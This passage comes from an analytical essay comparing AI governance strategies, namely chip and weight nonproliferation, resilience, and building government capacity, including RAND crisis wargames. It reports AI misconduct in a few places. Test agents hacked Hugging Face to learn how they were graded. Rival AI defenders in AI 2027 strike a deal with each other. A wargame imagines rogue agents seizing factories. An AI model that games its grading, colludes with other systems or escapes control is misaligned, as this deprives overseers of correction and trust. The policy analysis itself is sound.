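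A group might also obtain the weights of a finished model, remove its safeguards, and use it without the developer's knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to limit which employees can access the weights and to vet those employees more thoroughly, and they want governments to share what they know about hackers. These measures are meant to stop insiders who believe AI should be free, as well as terrorists. They aren't meant to stop the most capable states, because that could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. Hendrycks and colleagues think publicly releasing weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction may be a much greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because anyone could then use the weights forever. They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as an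 expert virologist.

Finally, someone might misuse a model through an ordinary online service. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who want sensitive capabilities, so that a virologist, for example, could still get access. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test these safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. But they are wary of licensing developers, since good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest presuming that developers are partly liable when someone uses their models to do great harm.

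This strategy is much narrower than the licensing law in the example. It controls the sale of chips and forbids a small class of open releases, but companies could keep training and selling most models without permission.

### A test for people who might be wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor think that compromise, which politicians tend to seek when experts disagree, would fail for AI because the two futures call for opposite measures. If a superintelligent system could escape control, people would want a few closely supervised developers. If AI remains a tool, most of the danger comes from people and companies using it for their own ends, and concentrating AI in a few hands makes that danger worse.

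The AI Futures Project calls this a straw man, saying that few if any safety groups want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. Most real proposals are rules for those companies or treaties between countries, which the group argues would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control. That is a good answer for rules that bind only the leading developers, but it doesn't cover the ban on open virology models that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, so some of the conflict remains.

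Narayanan and Kapoor also reject using probabilities to settle the matter. They argue that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, which car insurers have, or an exact model, which poker players have, and that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither. Even the direction of a policy's effect may be uncertain, since a restriction could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not class as a speculative risk. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The group also points out that in early March 2020, some commentators thought a severe pandemic was unlikely because predicting one required too many unproven assumptions. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of treating a danger as zero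 because nobody can measure it.

That accusation is unfair, because Narayanan and Kapoor propose a way to choose policies rather than doing nothing. Their test, which needs no probabilities, is that a policy should "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind it are wrong. This is stricter than robustness, because a measure must never do worse than leaving it out. With the invented scores, licensing fails badly, because it loses 40 points in the harmless future and doing nothing loses none. Defences also fail, by 5 points, because they cost money. However, that future contained no danger of any kind. The future Narayanan and Kapoor expect still has hackers, terrorists and pandemics, so good defences would probably repay their cost.

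They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Licensing AI developers might violate this principle, while paying for defences would not. The AI Futures Project asks whether their own aim of stopping AI from entrenching discrimination would satisfy it. Many regulations rest on beliefs that some reasonable person rejects, so the principle works better as a reason to demand more evidence for coercive rules than as a veto on them.

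### Evidence and the four kinds of resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to judge every AI policy partly by the evidence it produces. They would fund research on how criminals and terrorists actually use AI, because existing incident databases rely on news reports. They would also require companies to disclose more about use and failures, and support joint projects between researchers who disagree. The goal of gathering evidence can favor either open or closed models, since outsiders can study an open model more easily, but a company can more easily watch for misuse of a model it keeps on its own servers.

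They also want more funding for research that takes the normal-technology view seriously, and say that current safety research neglects it. The AI Futures Project disputes this. It estimates that conference papers on topics such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) by at least ten to one.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI that finds software flaws would be counterproductive because such tools tend to help defenders more than attackers. A finding that the tools no longer favored defenders would change their conclusion.

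Their case for resilience draws on work by Marchant and Stevens, who distinguish policies that act before harm occurs from those that act afterwards. Precaution requires knowledge of the risks before release, which is hard to get for AI. Liability works after the event, but a court may struggle to establish what caused the harm. A resilience policy prepares in advance to limit whatever harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the possible measures into four groups:

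- **Protecting society's foundations.** Governments would support institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building capacity.** Examples include research on risks, disclosure by developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
- **Direct defences.** These include early warning systems, reporting of accidents, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders, such as software makers, to use AI.
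- **Spreading AI and authority.** Governments would promote competition, including through open model releases, make AI widely available for defence, and divide oversight among several regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their proposed measures as "no regret" policy, except for spreading AI and authority. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same measures and calls the pair "maybe 75% allies". Narayanan and Kapoor admit that spreading AI could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they recommend doing it cautiously for now while preparing to change course.

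Open releases therefore fail the normal-technology view's own test, since they could do harm if that view is wrong. Readiness to change course helps only when a measure can be reversed. A government can reverse a competition policy or merge its regulators, but it can't recall released weights. It would have to stop open releases before anyone published the first dangerous model, which requires an evaluation that detects the danger in time.

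The recommendation also relies on a judgement about how likely different futures are. Narayanan and Kapoor call their forecast the "median outcome", and accepting a measure that would backfire in another future makes sense only if that future is fairly unlikely. They avoid giving a number, but they still need something like a probability to justify open releases.

One of the no-regret measures, encouraging power grid operators to hand their defence to AI, could also be a serious mistake if that AI is misaligned. The AI Futures Project points out that there is no defence if attackers and defenders both rely on misaligned AI. In its *AI 2027* scenario, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal between themselves.

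### Whether a restriction can hold

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can enforce nonproliferation. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and a state can easily afford to train a leading model. Criminals will ignore licensing rules. As better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of training, inspectors would have to watch more and more data centres to maintain the same restriction.

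The point about wealthy states mostly doesn't apply to Hendrycks and colleagues, who don't expect to stop superpowers from building AI. Falling costs are a bigger problem for them. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that a developer needs many chips to reach the frontier, but not that a particular dangerous capability will always need as many chips as it does today. A group can also avoid the cost of training a model by downloading a finished one. Chip controls are therefore weakest against the small groups they are supposed to stop, unless governments and companies also keep the weights of dangerous models secure.

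Both sides compare AI with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues liken chips to enriched uranium because they are difficult to make and officials can count them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) emphasise that nuclear controls have required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think the controls had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. They say AI has no such bottleneck, because the core techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months.

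Their claim about bottlenecks is too strong, because chips can also limit how much AI a country uses. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that this matters more than a research lead of a few months. A country with more chips can run more experiments and more AI systems, even if its rival knows how to build an equally good model.

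But the analogy fails for model weights because, unlike uranium, they can be copied any number of times once stolen. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, whereas the same questions keep recurring as new digital technologies appear. Nuclear history is still a useful guide to tracking chips between countries, but it offers little help in controlling a model that is already public.

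Past nonproliferation efforts may also be a guide to cooperation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure nuclear and chemical materials in Russia, since neither country wanted terrorists to get them. Hendrycks and colleagues hope China would guard its AI chips for the same selfish reason.

### The risks of relying on a few companies

Even a restriction that works could make society more fragile. If thousands of applications run on one model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A country that relies on keeping model weights secret may also have little protection when they leak. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the deep access that some safety research needs.

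The AI Futures Project responds that a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorists would find it easier to deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Concentration in AI likewise makes it easier to impose a decision, such as an order to stop training. The comparison doesn't address the worry about shared flaws, because a hospital is still safer if its backup system runs on a different model. A government could try to get both benefits by closely supervising the few companies at the frontier while encouraging variety among the older models that most services use.

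Concentration also gives companies a reason to exaggerate. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) takes a warning from Anthropic seriously but objects to using it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. The liability rule that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer would at least not give established firms a licence they would want to protect, although small firms might struggle to insure themselves against a catastrophe.

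### What a few months could buy

Kapoor and Narayanan continued the argument in May 2026 in an exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised their original essay and agreed that the economy still looked normal, with average growth and unemployment below 5%, but asked what would happen if they were wrong. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he argues that AI develops dangerous capabilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

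Their reply describes three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It acts on harm that people expect but have not yet seen. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention doesn't need all three to be extraordinary, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be.

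A legislative ban on releasing expert-level virology models would have two of these marks. Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would too, because it acts before any attack and burdens suppliers who have done nothing wrong, yet Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening. Screening seems more acceptable because honest customers still receive their orders, so the amount of legitimate use a rule blocks should also count.

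They also worry that restrictions will escalate. A government that wants to keep a capability scarce may start by restricting open models, then paid access, and eventually where researchers can travel. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop. Their main precedent is encryption. The American government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This is a good example of overreach, but it also shows that a government can reverse a restriction on software.

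Their most important claim is that restriction delays public access to frontier capabilities by only a few months, because the public can use open-weight models and pay for access to leading ones. They conclude that governments should urgently invest in resilience, though they accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic is trying to use such a period by letting selected organisations secure their software with a powerful model.

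The value of a few months' head start depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in hospital software, and defenders get it four months before attackers. If they fix 150 flaws a month, 400 will remain when attackers get the model, and defenders will need less than three more months to finish. If they fix only 25 a month, 900 will remain and the work will take another three years.

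We can measure exposure by adding up the months that each flaw stays open to attack. The head start cuts this total by 84% for the fast defenders, from about 3,300 to 530, and by 19% for the slow ones, from 20,000 to 16,200. Slow defenders still avoid more months of exposure, because they would otherwise leave so many flaws open for so long. A short delay therefore helps even where defences are weak, but it leaves those defenders in serious danger. The delay helps much less if attackers steal the model in the first week, so its value depends on the information security that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

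Other dangers may take longer to address. Kapoor and Narayanan note that someone planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skill, and governments can obstruct each step. This requires new rules and inspections as well as software patches. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers systems that might escape control. He thinks that making this risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would use a pause to seek an international agreement.

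### Each strategy in the wrong future

The table gives a rough judgement of the main measures in two futures, one where AI remains a tool that people misuse and one where AI systems can escape human control.

| Measure | AI remains a tool | AI can escape control | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Some cost; slows some attackers | Limits who can build such systems, but not the leading companies | Possible, though agencies may resist |
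| Protecting weights | Helps against theft | Helps, but does not stop misbehaviour inside a company | Easy |
| Safeguards and customer checks | Help against misuse; hinder some research | Weak against a system that can evade them | Easy |
| Banning open virology models | Blocks some useful research | Limits one route to catastrophe | Possible by repeal |
| Expertise, reporting and early warning | Help | Help, but probably not enough | Easy |
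| Defences that rely on AI | Help | May fail together with the attacking systems | Hard once services depend on them |
| Open releases of frontier models | Help competition and research | Add developers and users to supervise | Impossible for released weights |

If AI remains a tool, the strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues holds up better than the general arguments against nonproliferation suggest. Protecting model weights and checking customers would still reduce theft and crime. Their ban on open virology models would slow some research, but far less than a ban on all open models. The chip rules carry a larger risk, because a government could later use the same inspectors and shutdown mechanisms to control ordinary computing.

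The nonproliferation measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose do little in the future where AI escapes control. The measures keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, but a leading company would probably develop the first such system. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this and rely on deterrence between states and separate controls inside companies to address that danger. Narayanan and Kapoor describe nonproliferation as appealing if superintelligence is coming, because governments could monitor the few remaining developers. But reducing the number of developers would not provide that benefit unless governments also monitored them.

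Resilience has the opposite weakness. The AI Futures Project compares it with ordinary computer security, which works well against criminals but not against a determined foreign intelligence service. The group argues that people facing very capable AI must also make sure the systems don't want to harm them, just as an agency facing foreign spies must make sure its own employees aren't working for the enemy. It accepts that monitoring and similar controls could give people more time while AI is close to human ability. Resilience would therefore still be worth having in this future, but it might not prevent a catastrophe.

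Governments may also fail to carry out a resilience strategy, because it requires legislators, several agencies, software makers and local hospitals to act together. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American federal government is not good at this, and that by May 2026 it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. In the licensing example, defences lose their advantage if they work badly. A government should therefore judge resilience by the defences it is likely to build, which may be much worse than the ones its advisers recommend.

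People can support defences without accepting the normal-technology view. *ai is not normal technology* (2026) rejects it but says that view's policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down defenders is especially dangerous if adversaries are gaining powerful AI. It also says the West should keep control of the technology's direction, which would be difficult to combine with releasing the best models to everyone.

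### The 2025 premises after a year of progress

Narayanan and Kapoor based their strategy on several predictions, some of which looked much weaker by late 2026. The prediction of slow economic change held up best. Thompson's figures for growth and employment in May 2026 were consistent with it, although an economy can look normal while a dangerous capability develops.

They also predicted that organisations would continue to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm. In their main example, a tool for detecting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals after doing well in internal tests. The AI Futures Project objected that people were already adopting AI without waiting for their institutions, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, December 2026) concluded that AI was rapidly becoming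 integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption was outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This undermines the prediction of slow adoption, and it makes resilience more urgent and harder to achieve.

The 2025 essay also treated unreliability as a major barrier to useful AI agents. In May 2026, a post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledged mounting evidence of agents working for very long periods on some tasks with little or no human help.

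A more serious problem emerged that summer, when hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. Neither export controls nor a ban on open releases could have prevented this, because the agents belonged to a leading American developer. But the incident also contradicted the 2025 essay, which held that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

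Experts disagree about what the incident means. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the main lesson is that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan say that known methods would have prevented the incident, but that controlling more capable agents will require new research. They also think it supports their view that AI progress is continuous, since the public learned about misbehaving agents while the agents were still bad at hiding what they did and far from causing serious harm. This is somewhat reassuring, but agents that hide their behaviour well are probably less likely to come to public attention. Others have become far more alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, though Mowshowitz adds that many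 sceptics remain.

The incidents have brought the two strategies closer together. Kapoor and Narayanan now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already proposed liability when people misuse a model. Kapoor and Narayanan are also less sure that AI favours defenders in cybersecurity. They admit they underestimated how quickly hacking capabilities could improve, and say these may soon make widespread attacks possible. Their 2025 objection to restricting such capabilities applied only if the balance between attackers and defenders did not change. If it has changed, their reasoning no longer rules out withholding the most capable hacking models while defenders repair their systems.

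## Preparing governments to act later

By spring 2026, both sides of the debate over restriction and resilience agreed that governments needed more expertise and better information about AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, based a strategy on this agreement. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and put enormous effort into preparing to regulate well later. In the licensing example, the government would neither adopt licensing nor rule it out. It would hire people who understand AI, collect information from developers and prepare for emergencies, so that it could introduce licensing quickly if the danger proved real.

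### Four assumptions

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions. First, there is a real possibility that transformative AI, their term for AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years. Second, nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will pose or how best to govern them. Third, a technology this powerful, with both military and civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight. Fourth, governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

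The first assumption is modest. The expert panel described earlier gave a combined 35% chance to an impact by 2040 at least as large as agriculture's, and although that period is slightly longer, the chance is not remote. The second assumption describes deep uncertainty. The argument depends most on the fourth, because a government that could recruit and train a regulator in a month would lose almost nothing by waiting. The fourth assumption also creates a difficulty for the strategy, since institutions that take years to build may not be ready in the futures where AI advances fastest.

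### Between the market and the precautionary principle

Some libertarian writers, such as Adam Thierer, want "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but add no new rules for AI. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this, because they think overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by leading countries to burn dirtier fuels instead. But almost nobody wants to leave nuclear weapons to the market. If AI becomes comparably important to armies, governments will intervene whatever their ideology, and an unprepared government may regulate harshly or incompetently. The libertarian position therefore depends on an unstated assumption that AI probably won't become that powerful.

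A libertarian could accept all of this and still prefer a weak regulator, expecting it to do less. Bullock (2026) replies that companies would also suffer if sudden public alarm forced an ignorant government to act, so they might prefer one that could aim its rules at the actual problem.

The strict form of the precautionary principle would prohibit advanced AI until developers proved it safe. Winter and Bullock object that regulation can itself do more harm than the risk it addresses. Some scholars answer that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock respond that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, which puts infinite stakes on both sides. They add that research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies stopped. They therefore rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually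 benefited society in the long run. But humanity survived every past technology, so their record is weak evidence about one that might be far more dangerous.

Their argument against regulating based on forecasts is stronger. In 1992 the United States Congress passed a law on home taping of music, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Once a legislature has chosen an approach, changing it is slow and difficult.

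### What governments would build

The first step is to gather information. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency rules, which make companies publish facts about their models, from reporting rules, which make them tell a government agency in confidence and so can cover more sensitive details. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule under which about five companies would each have emailed the Commerce Department every few months about matters such as internal safety tests and the protection of model weights. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Once reporting works, independent auditors would check whether companies' safety plans are adequate and whether the companies follow them.

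Employees are another source of information. American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, but a developer can create a serious danger without breaking the law. Winter and Bullock's example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers to an appropriate agency.

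Winter and Bullock also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a system whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, while an agency could have revised it much sooner. But the fixed figure was probably meant to assure small companies that the law would never reach them, and an agency able to update the definition could also widen it to include them.

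The testing proposals would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, a statutory basis and more money. Its British counterpart receives roughly ten times as much funding. The proposals would also loosen hiring rules and might create a reserve corps of private-sector experts for emergencies. Security matters because a government can no longer control how people use a model once a foreign state has copied it. The government would write voluntary standards for protecting model weights and make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts.

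Governments also keep their options open by not passing laws that rule them out. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Because Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, Winter and Bullock reasoned that it would probably not reverse such a ban or replace the state laws with federal ones. They favored overriding state rules only after the federal government had settled on its own approach.

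Most of these measures inform a government, but few would let it act. Postponing a decision keeps the option open only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials punished a company over a contract negotiation by using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime.

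Their caution is reasonable, but the government in the example could detect a danger early and still need a year of legislation before it could license anyone. Winter and Bullock mention one way to avoid this delay, a conditional rule that stays inactive until a stated event occurs, but they do not say what the event or the rule should be.

### Steps, hedges and triggers

Researchers at RAND have worked on what a government might do with such capacity. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six archetypal strategies and draw from them several no-regret steps, meant as the foundation of whatever strategy the country later adopts. Mazarr has also recommended five steps for making society more competitive, which RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* lists:

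- build AI competence in the public sector
- spread awareness of AI and skill in using it across society
- use AI and targeted laws to improve the information environment
- combine AI with institutional reform to cut bureaucracy
- support uses of AI that widen opportunity.

A country would benefit from most of these in any future, even one where AI disappoints. But they are closer to goals than measures, and only the first would help much in an emergency.

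In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that if governments expect the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, fear of losing the race could push them into conflict. Drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Their aim is to avoid disaster during the race and keep long-term options open whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

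This protects options against war, whereas Winter and Bullock protect them mainly against bad law. It is also harder to call a no-regret measure, because new military capabilities cost far more than a reporting rule and a rival may see them as a threat. An AI industry that could withstand attack would also be harder to sabotage, which would weaken the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues count on to stop any one state from racing ahead.

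Neither strategy specifies when officials should change course. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods that was largely drafted by language models under the direction of RAND researchers. They found that the methods share serious weaknesses, such as tests that models soon master and a lack of past forecasts to check. They therefore advise governments to plan for a range of futures and match each kind of policy to the evidence relevant to it.

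| Kind of policy | What should prompt a change | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A model demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if nobody has released it | Access to unreleased models and people able to test them |
| Research, computing infrastructure and training of specialists | Nothing; support continues whatever the forecasts | Steady funding |
| Help for workers | Job losses, falling wages or shifts in productivity | Retraining programmes, portable benefits and money for unemployment insurance |

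Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise any strategy that assumes slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They would also monitor reasoning on unfamiliar problems, productivity across the economy, the cost of training runs, whether spending more still improves the models, and performance on tasks that matter to national security. Participants at a January meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) preferred similar indicators to benchmark scores, which they considered a poor guide to strategic risk. They wanted to look for systems that automate much of research, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes.

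The second trigger depends on information that only the companies have. Sarma and colleagues note that a company may not want to measure or share how far it has automated its own research while its competitors share nothing. A reporting rule like the one Winter and Bullock propose would supply that information, but someone would still have to define "substantially".

### Rehearsing the crisis

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are based on the view that American policy on advanced AI will probably develop more through crises than through laws passed in advance. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the president on national security, in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss what to recommend, receive news that usually makes the crisis worse, and then discuss their recommendations again.

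Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran one scenario four times with different groups. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide and seizing factories.

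The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. A government can't mobilise against a country and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so information about who was responsible would have been very valuable, but the participants had no quick way to get it.

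They also did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or how to shut down infected machines without shutting down everything. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care, communications that the agents could not compromise, a way to counterattack, and a private channel to Beijing. They also wanted plans for working with companies and foreign governments and for talking to the public, though they disagreed about whether citizens should destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some responses made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military networks, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends stronger infrastructure, more AI expertise in government and further wargames.

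Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts. The results are a useful checklist, but they don't show which preparations matter most. The organisers wanted to learn which capabilities participants wished they had, and the exercise didn't make participants choose between them, so a long list was almost certain. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with some of the missing capabilities supplied, which would be a better test of which ones matter.

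*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of another scenario, in which American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already built AGI and asks for government support. Participants who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' views on that advantage also affected how seriously they considered helping American developers in ways that might destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China or speed up American work, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American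 lead to reach an understanding with China.

The participants all had the same briefing, so better institutions alone would not have produced agreement. They asked for the ability to assess quickly whether AGI gives a durable advantage, but that may be impossible to establish during a crisis. This strengthens the case for Frelinger and Mueller's approach, because a country that could withstand a rival's lead would have less reason to take risks to prevent it.

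The capabilities people want also depend on the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports proposals for a third scenario, about biological threats. They include disease surveillance, early warning, better intelligence and monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. Skilled staff would be useful in all three scenarios, but switches for disabling robots would be useful in only one.

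### What preparation costs and when it fails

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would place a negligible burden on companies and help in a wide range of futures. The licensing example gives a rough idea of how much they could help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that slow response to an alarm loses an unprepared government 15 points in the dangerous future, but a prepared government only 5. If the probability of danger is 0.3, the unprepared government should ignore the alarm and rely on its defences. The prepared government should act on the alarm, which leaves it 1.85 points better off, as in the earlier case where delay lost 5 points. Preparation is therefore worth 1.85 points, minus the cost of preparing.

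In this example, preparation is a small cost with no benefit for someone who puts the probability of danger below about 0.24, because they would not want late licensing even after an alarm. The example understates the value of real capacity, which has other uses, such as improving the tests themselves. Still, some people would reasonably regret paying for preparation, so "low-regret" would be a more accurate term than "no-regret".

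Winter and Bullock accept that much of the money might be wasted. They argue that with stakes this high, even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost of a measure "a thousand times over", and that governments should spend almost without limit. Sarma and colleagues warn against this kind of reasoning, since a planner can defend any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Expertise and legislative time are also tighter constraints than money. Few people can test a frontier model, and a legislature that spends months on one AI bill has less time for the next. Winter and Bullock's argument supports a much larger budget, but it does not help a government decide which preparations should come first.

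#### Powers that outlast their purpose

Officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them. In the example, a government that licensed at once, whatever the test found, would have an expected score of −34. If preparation created even an 11% chance of that happening, it would do more harm than good. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting rules, tests and better hiring don't allow anyone to restrict anything, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. This reply is convincing for those measures, but less so for definitions that an agency can widen by itself.

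White House oversight, one of Winter and Bullock's safeguards, offers little protection if the White House itself misuses the power. A reader of Bullock's article said that the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence. Winter and Bullock suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This might help, but it would require reliable tests of whether the systems refuse.

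Winter and Bullock say their measures will mostly become redundant if AI progress stalls. They also say regulatory regimes are hard to undo, which means an agency might survive long after it was needed. This could do real damage if the agency had the power to block models, though an unnecessary reporting rule would waste little. A legislature could put an expiry date on any power to restrict AI and let reporting and testing continue indefinitely.

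#### Capacity that arrives too late

Leaders of some frontier companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Sarma and colleagues concede that if this is right, many of their recommended preparations might not be ready in time, and events could make the rest obsolete. Preparation therefore helps least if human-level AI arrives that soon, even though that possibility is one of the strongest reasons to prepare. They conclude that governments should begin at once and prioritize whatever they can finish quickly. On that basis, a reporting rule, a reserve list of experts and a tested plan for contacting companies and foreign governments should come before a new agency.

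Winter and Bullock would add that a late start makes every other strategy worse. This is true of a licensing regime, which needs the same staff, but less true of a simple prohibition, such as a ban on releasing certain model weights. A government could announce such a ban with little expertise, though it would struggle to enforce it well.

#### Triggers that nobody acts on

Governments may see a warning and do nothing. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years. Sarma and colleagues observe that policy did not change dramatically after any one of these events. They conclude that governments should use indicators for continuing assessment rather than commit in advance to particular responses. Thresholds are hard to specify, people dispute what crossing them means, and the right response depends on circumstances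 nobody can foresee.

Caution about automatic rules is sound, because a law that imposes a specific remedy when a condition is met may impose the wrong one. But a trigger that leads only to further assessment is easy to ignore. A compromise would set the procedure in advance and leave the remedy open. For example, once an independent evaluator reported a specified capability, the law could require a named official to decide within 30 days whether to restrict the model, and to publish the reasons. The official could still decide badly, but could not ignore the report.

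#### Preparation in place of action

Politicians who fund a testing institute can say they have dealt with AI, and companies may welcome a strategy that postpones binding rules. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, presents radical optionality in the newsletter *Import AI 456* as a third way between regulating and not regulating. Industry support is a reason to ask what the companies would oppose, though it doesn't make the idea wrong. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, Bullock discussed the worry that the idea is convenient for industry.

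Winter and Bullock argue that supporters of stricter rules should back these measures because, in their judgement in April 2026, a treaty against frontier AI or a moratorium on data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Bullock adds that someone who wants tough regulation should still prefer preparation to the status quo. That is true only if preparation doesn't make tougher rules less likely. Preparation could make them less likely by relieving political pressure, or more likely by uncovering evidence of danger and training the people who would enforce them.

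Up to that April, there was little sign in the United States that preparation was crowding out anything else. The federal reporting rule was dead, the testing body still had no statutory basis, and Congress had treated a bipartisan bill to create a federal evaluation programme as symbolic, with no serious prospect of passing.

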